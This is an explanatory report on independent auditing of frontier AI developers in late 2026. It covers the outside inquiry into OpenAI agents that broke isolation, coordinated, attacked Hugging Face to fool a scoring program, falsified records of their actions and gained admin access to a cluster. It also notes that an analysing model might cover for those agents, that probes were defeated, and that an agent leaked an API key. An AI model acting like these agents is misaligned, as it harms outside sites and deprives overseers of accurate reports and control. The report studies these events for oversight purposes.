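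It is usually best for the assessor to use the company's model but not rely on it alone. A model from another company can read the same transcripts, and people can look closely at the ones where the two models disagree. Petri 3.0 makes it easier to change auditor models. The assessor should also keep the planted cases secret from the company, which could otherwise train its model to find them. If people can confirm a finding in the records, it doesn't matter which model reported it, but the assessor cannot rely on the company's model alone to conclude that there was nothing to find.

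### Monitors that read internal activity

Most automated auditors depend on what a model writes, including its reasoning, but this writing may become a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have changed their priorities partly for this reason (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic, 3 December 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

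The team used to aim for a complete explanation of how neural networks work, but now gives more attention to research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions. Lindsey says that tools that translate internal activity into text are proving practical, and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on them on real traffic. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

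An alarm from such a monitor therefore gives an assessor good reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm does not prove that nothing happened. An agent cannot mislead these monitors simply by writing a false account of what it did, but they can fail in other ways. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although this required access to the probe or control over the model's training.

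### What developers spend on monitoring

In its August post on pacing, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. The percentage applies only to activity that OpenAI monitors, and OpenAI added that the share varies a lot from one kind of work to another. TNW's article on California stated the figure more broadly, saying that OpenAI "already spends 20% of compute watching its own systems".

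For every $100 of computing that it monitors, OpenAI spends about $20 on monitoring. OpenAI did not publish what share of its computing it monitors, but if the share were a quarter, monitoring would add about 5% to the total. TNW's earlier report, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, gave the 20% figure correctly and said a spokesperson had explained that it reflects internal research.

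The August system covered all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covered every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful and expensive AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious finding. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

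A developer can afford monitoring that adds 20% to its computing costs, but the expense grows with the developer's activity. An outside assessor who wanted to repeat all this monitoring would need a computing budget a fifth as large as the developer's own for the same work, and no existing non-profit has that. Testing the developer's monitor with planted cases is much cheaper. Reading 200 transcripts of 115,000 tokens each, or 23 million tokens in total, would cost $345 even at Claude Opus 4.1's price. The main expense would be paying people to write the cases. If each convincing example took an expert one eight-hour day at $100 an hour, 200 examples would cost $160,000.

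## What did the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack require?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. Most of these were trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked so that they could make cheating look legitimate. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents had broken in, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

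OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They agreed the terms on 29 July and published their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. It describes in unusual detail what they had to work with and where this was inadequate.

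### Six days instead of two

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 others and a full copy of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day. The investigators submitted a draft on 1 August, saying they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and another two on 15 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, and had interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

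The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered, so they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. With the smaller set of transcripts, they could identify the writers of only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided the larger set, in which the investigators found the definite or likely writers of 99 out of 100 messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators put the final coverage at a little over 90%.

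Other assessors could use this check whenever a company gives them a selection of its records and they have a second record to compare it with. The check can reveal that the selection is incomplete, but it would miss activity the company had removed from both records. In this case, OpenAI supplied both.

The extra visits produced findings that a report based on the two planned days would have left out. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the team learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified records of their actions and that one agent had coordinated much of the cheating. He wrote that the team reached a decent understanding of many of these points only on the final day.

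### What it cost

METR took no payment but accepted free API credits from OpenAI. It used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript. The total is ten times what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost to produce.

The investigators' time was probably worth much less than the computing bill. If all three had worked full-time for the four weeks up to publication, they would have put in about 480 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that comes to $48,000, or about an eighth of the bill. This estimate leaves out the time of the OpenAI staff who gathered data and answered questions.

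Besides money, the investigators needed OpenAI to relax its usual limits. OpenAI raised the amount they could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the third visit. It also let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters, which had interfered with the analysis.

### How AI did most of the reading

The transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels, according to *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026). At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 working years to read that much. The investigators would have needed nearly 1,700 readers to finish in six eight-hour days.

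The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. The model listed relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, looked up their context and wrote reports. The investigators read parts of these reports, many of the original messages and selected passages from the transcripts.

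This worked best when a search produced only a few results. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten results, and the investigators judged three to six of them genuine. None of those agents alerted anyone. People can check ten passages in an afternoon, but checking them doesn't show how many the search missed.

The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final results, and more computing power would have given them even more to read.

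### Errors, excuses and possible deception

Wijk and colleagues describe three limitations of relying on AI in this way. The most straightforward is that the AI agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records altogether. A later search found them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still overlooked several cases. The investigators expect they missed other errors too.

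GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries may also have been too charitable, as the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the other attackers were planning their work.

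The third limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol might have deceived the investigators. During the attack it had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about this could have made it more likely to cover for them. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

These problems matter most for the report's conclusion that the agents rarely tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks. That conclusion depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having reported such attempts when it saw them. The investigators also say their searches could have missed stronger examples.

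They still judged that a similar inquiry would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. Using AI made the inquiry possible in six days on site, but it also introduced errors, most of which they thought a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided.

Greenblatt thinks the problem is getting worse because the difficulty of understanding incidents is growing faster than AI's ability to explain them. The analysing agents were about as capable as the attackers, yet they often misunderstood what had happened, and each could read only a tiny fraction of the material at once. The investigators also had advantages that may not last. For example, the attackers reasoned in ordinary language, and there was no strong reason to think GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage the inquiry.

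### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour, and the investigators found that it had. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat.

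The agreement excluded several questions that matter at least as much to the public:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked

The inquiry also excluded what the agents did after 13 July. Over the next six days they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that this was outside METR's remit and that OpenAI has said little about it.

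The investigators' task also did not include checking OpenAI's most reassuring claims. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. An outside assessor could verify a claim this specific, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication.

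The investigators could not retrieve records from OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers. It provided more data when asked, though not always immediately. On 3 August the investigators proposed a fuller set of records but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option to save time, then supplied most of what they wanted in mid-August.

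OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version had over 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The statement gives readers some protection because METR could have changed it if it had disagreed with OpenAI about an important redaction.

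OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would have been different without it.

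### Was it independent?

Senator Richard Blumenthal complained in a 9 September letter to OpenAI, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit", provided data on only one week of the agents' activity and limited other access. Some commenters on online forums thought that three people were far too few and that using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate its own conduct would be unacceptable if models were scheming. Others argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it, supplied the computing and could refuse to invite the same people again.

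Just before the inquiry began, METR itself had set a higher standard. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR thought a thorough investigation would need. The table compares those requirements with what the investigators got.

| METR's standard | The inquiry |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
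| Complete transcripts, or copies of the test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of message-board activity in one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, four weeks in all |

METR had also said that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did. The report calls the exercise "an excellent precedent", citing the unredacted transcripts and OpenAI's willingness to answer questions during its own investigation. Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to cooperate to this extent.

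Later discoveries support the complaint about scope. On 4 September, nine days after the report came out, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) described another message board, found by outside researchers, where OpenAI agents working on a different test had exchanged thousands of messages over weeks. Five days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that independent researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more sites. The agreement had ruled out asking whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern, but evidence of such a pattern was on the public internet.

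There is less evidence that OpenAI's influence distorted the answers to the seven questions. The report described the falsified records and the agents' failure to alert anyone, neither of which flatters OpenAI. The investigators also found that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scoring program. Platformer, like many others, had believed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that most agents already had them, but still lists the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. The investigators reached their own view of the motive, so the inquiry's terms probably restricted the questions more than they changed the answers.

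### Cost and pace

Three people with a lot of computing power and a cooperative company reconstructed the main events of a very large incident in four weeks. They finished 44 days after the last day they examined. A full investigation to METR's standard would have taken longer and cost more, but nobody has published a price for one.

The $400,000 bill is a poor guide to the cost of investigating ordinary incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents at major developers acting against their users' intentions. Investigating all of them at that price would cost $17.6 million, but a single agent that fakes a result leaves far less to read than the Hugging Face attack did. Faults in everyday products may cost even less to investigate. If a hiring agent mishandled 1,300 applications, and its transcripts were as long as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average,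 reading them all once would cost about $2,200 at Claude Opus 4.1's price.

Larger incidents would put more strain on people than on budgets. If the cost of using models fell 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI found on simpler tests, AI could then repeat all the reading in this inquiry for about $31,000. But the investigators already had more analysis than they could read. For an incident ten times as large, they would need either more people who could judge the analysis or AI reports they could trust with less checking.

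## How much access do outside assessors need?

An assessor needs enough access to check the claim at issue. A researcher can buy a hiring tool to test whether it favours some names over others, but needs a developer's records, and probably has to talk to its staff, to find out whether the developer's own agents have been switching off its security systems. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments used only public information and public products. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began to offer a few assessors much more access, on terms that differ considerably.

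### What each kind of access adds

Assessors can prove that a fault exists using only the public product. Anyone with an account can test a hiring tool with paired CVs, and METR evaluated three Chinese models without their makers' help. But a customer sees only what the product does. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely shows the exact conditions under which a company ran its own tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

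Seeing a model's full reasoning helps an assessor tell a mistake from deception. Suppose a hiring agent reports that it has read all 40 applications when it opened only 30. It may have lost count, but if its reasoning includes a remark that the employer is unlikely to check, the assessor has evidence of deception. Developers often hide this reasoning from customers, so assessors have to ask for it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company that took part gave METR its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning.

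A model's written reasoning may leave out what matters, and access to the model's internal workings gives an assessor a way to check. Anthropic's researchers used this access to suppress signals linked to the model recognising that it was being tested, and some kinds of misconduct increased. They could not have learned that from the model's answers. To repeat the experiment, an outside assessor would need specialised skills and either a copy of the model or permission to run tools on the developer's computers.

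Company documents can show what a developer knows or believes but has not published. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two.

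Documents are better evidence when the assessor chooses them. Suppose a company withholds 5% of its incident records. If the company selects what to hand over, the assessor may never notice the gap. If the assessor instead picks 60 entries at random from an index of the records and asks for each one, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This works only if the index still lists the withheld records. The Hugging Face investigators learned from a similar check that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete.

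Interviews help an assessor make sense of the documents. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He said auditors "need access to people, primarily". An engineer can point to the few records that matter, or mention that a monitoring system described in company policy has been off for a month. Staff can also describe decisions that nobody wrote down. Chiodo wants an audit team to include a counterpart for every role on the development team, so that someone is qualified to examine each part of the work.

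Assessors also need to check what a developer's staff tell them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of sabotage, using evidence that included internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. On many points the reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. They did not think their methods would work against a developer trying to game the review.

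### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company. At the two highest levels, the auditor assumes even less and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. An AAL-4 audit could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived the auditor about anything important.

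A developer might claim that it monitors all its internal agents. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor on one system and accept the company's account of where else it runs. An AAL-2 auditor might compare that account with internal logs and interview the engineers who maintain the monitor. Either auditor could miss computers that the company had left out of its records. To rule out such an omission, an AAL-4 auditor would need evidence of the company's computing that the company could not have falsified.

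The nearest existing examples suggest roughly how long the lower levels take. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, which at the time meant work like METR's pre-release evaluations, often lasting a few weeks. The company-wide view in AAL-2 is closer to METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published that study three weeks after Anthropic announced that METR's staff had started work there, but it covered a single question, and a full AAL-2 audit would probably take longer. The paper also treats auditing as ongoing, combining periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major releases or incidents and continuous automated checks on things that change quickly.

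The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the best. Since some assessors already work at that level, other companies could adopt it without waiting for new methods. The paper also recommends that the leading companies, whose systems could do the most harm, aim for AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so it recommends that governments, donors and companies fund research and early trials.

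This is a sensible order. But staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and all three organisations would probably get more work and more access if companies accepted the proposal.

### The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed that frontier developers host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company and have access close to that of an employee. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

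The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do likewise. Both companies also signed up to a White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions behind it and question employees directly. They can therefore check whether a company keeps its safety promises, which a test of the finished model cannot show. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

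On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders can instead study the private evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks.

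*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the METR team had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto publication.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* promises them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each organisation has its own terms.

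| Arrangement | People and time | Scope | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposal | Evaluators inside each frontier developer | Access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Evaluators publish; Anthropic can redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Risk assessments with employee-like access | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
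| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Using models' internal workings to monitor and correct training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | OpenAI's general rules on publication and disclosure |
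| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce controls the report; OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research has the longest stated term of the four at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether tests can provoke models to do so, whether models have done so in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that testing only the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

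METR can choose what to look for within the training run that OpenAI selected. It can test checkpoints, read records of the run and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged, so it may find misbehaviour that they missed. But this agreement does not let METR examine other runs.

Goodfire's work looks least like an audit, because its main audience is OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though it is awkward to write a critical report about a company that might still become a buyer.

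Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest public account of the terms of access. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything more. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

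### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

Altman promised outside researchers "employee-level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, although he welcomes the pilot. He considers the four organisations good choices and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which he finds plausible. But its announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

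OpenAI could reply that the pilot is only a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that has broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. Few employees of a large company can see everything either, and a team that studies one training run closely may learn more than a team that spends six weeks looking across the whole company.

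The more important difference is who decides what the assessor sees next. In the Hugging Face inquiry, investigators found falsified records only on their third visit, after OpenAI agreed to supply far more transcripts than it first offered. An assessor who follows an unexpected lead at OpenAI may need the company's permission just when it has most reason to refuse. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a long appeal would use up much of a six-week stay.

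Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours and from one engineer's misunderstanding, but an employee's warning about something nobody recorded may never reach the public. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

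### What redaction removes

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how much a company may remove from a report. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

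The loss of the redacted evidence is more serious because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Readers know what METR concluded but cannot judge whether they would have agreed.

A lighter review, published 16 days earlier, gave Anthropic more power over METR but led to no redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal report. The reviewers had agreed to it before the October arrangement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic did neither, and its review of the draft did not change the conclusions. A report by an assessor who has seen little will contain few secrets to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

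Chiodo objects to redaction altogether. He told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to withhold information in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because a full account of the weaknesses in a company's security would help attackers. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, makes a narrower objection that is harder to answer. She expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

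Amodei's proposal and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI both rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But a passage can be both confidential and embarrassing. If an assessor found that a company's monitor missed a third of its agents' activity, the company could honestly say that publishing the figure would help attackers, but redacting it would also spare the company bad publicity.

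The assessor's right to explain how redactions affected the conclusions helps with this, because the assessor can warn readers that something important is missing. A second protection is to let someone else read the full text. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which it describes as independent. Brundage and colleagues want boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators to receive unredacted audit reports. A regulator would be better placed than the company's own board to judge whether a redaction protected a secret or the company's reputation.

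Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, however serious those results are. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce discovered something similar under these terms, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

### Can assessors keep a company's secrets?

Companies have good reason to limit access, because thieves may be able to break into an assessor more easily than a developer. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026, which it described that August (METR, 2026).

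In March a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal server, using an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. An attacker asked an agent on the server to reveal its API key, the password that gives a program access to a company's models, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits, about 50% more than METR used in its whole Hugging Face inquiry. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use enormous numbers of tokens. The credits were also free, so METR had no bill to check.

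In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to reach unpublished test data through its public transcript viewer. The data should have come only from non-sensitive models, but it mistakenly included some output from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident, but it considers both near misses.

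A month before the first incident, METR (2026) described its existing protections, including six levels of confidentiality, codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, and rules that let only the researchers working on an evaluation see a model's output. These restrictions limited the damage in March because the researcher whose key the attacker stole had no access to sensitive material. They partly failed in May because some sensitive output was in the wrong database. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending.

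Embedding assessors reduces this risk. Anthropic and OpenAI supply equipment and workspace, so the most sensitive records don't have to leave their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive even for that. Such summaries would need careful checking, given how charitably GPT-5.6 Sol described the attackers' conduct in the Hugging Face inquiry.

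When these precautions require assessors to work on computers the company owns, the company may be able to see what they search for, and so learn what they suspect before they are ready to ask about it.

### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

Working on site also brings assessors close to the people whose work they have to judge. Chiodo imagines them enjoying staff drinks on Friday nights, until criticising the company means criticising people who are "almost your friends". Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

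Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so he cannot want them to stay away entirely. The practical problem is how to let auditors talk with staff without becoming their colleagues. Limiting auditors to a fixed term helps, as does having someone who has never worked on site review the draft. Companies could also rotate the auditors they host, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

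Formal rules deal better with conflicts of interest that come from money and careers than with those that come from friendship. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Brundage and colleagues want such periods to apply to people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who work on site. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but it could also use this power to keep out a known critic.

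The little evidence so far on whether close access makes assessors less frank is mixed. The Hugging Face investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, yet they admitted that worrying about future invitations had affected some of their judgement calls. But METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic's private data, still published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither case shows how frank an assessor would be after a year of working in a company's office.

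Some assessors have ties to AI companies before they start working in a company's offices. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. Critics have singled out some assessors for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long been concerned about AI. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies.

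A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer for the August report, but the connection matters more now that METR has agreed to assess OpenAI again. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It could also keep the investigator off the team for its new work at OpenAI.

In a broader defence, AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating their models. Excluding them all would leave very few people who could recognise a misleading answer about a training run. Assessors from outside the field have fewer friends in it, but they may still have commercial interests in it. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, also helps businesses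 and governments deploy AI.

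## Which laws require independent assessment, and who may carry it out?

No American law in force requires frontier developers to let outsiders audit them. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting in January 2028. California has passed laws about the auditors. The European Union relies largely on a voluntary code, and the White House has obtained promises from companies.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Outside assessment | Date |
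|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None required | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state recognition | None required of developers | State criteria due by January 2028 |
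| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling audits of compliance with state law | None required of developers | Auditors must register from January 2029 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Outside evaluation for those who sign the code, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| US executive order | Developers that volunteer | Government testing up to 30 days before release | June 2026 |
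| White House accord | Six signatories | An external auditor or evaluator | September 2026 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Licensed auditor every six months | One year after enactment, if Congress passes it |

### Illinois requires an audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, and the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

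According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois, California and New York laws share a common template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This definition covers only a few companies and excludes almost every vendor of hiring software.

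All three states make these companies publish a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires them to describe how they use outside assessors. But only Illinois requires an audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The Illinois auditor has the limited task of reporting whether the developer complied with the act's section on frameworks and making recommendations. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with that section. According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a summary by a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and publication must follow within 30 days.

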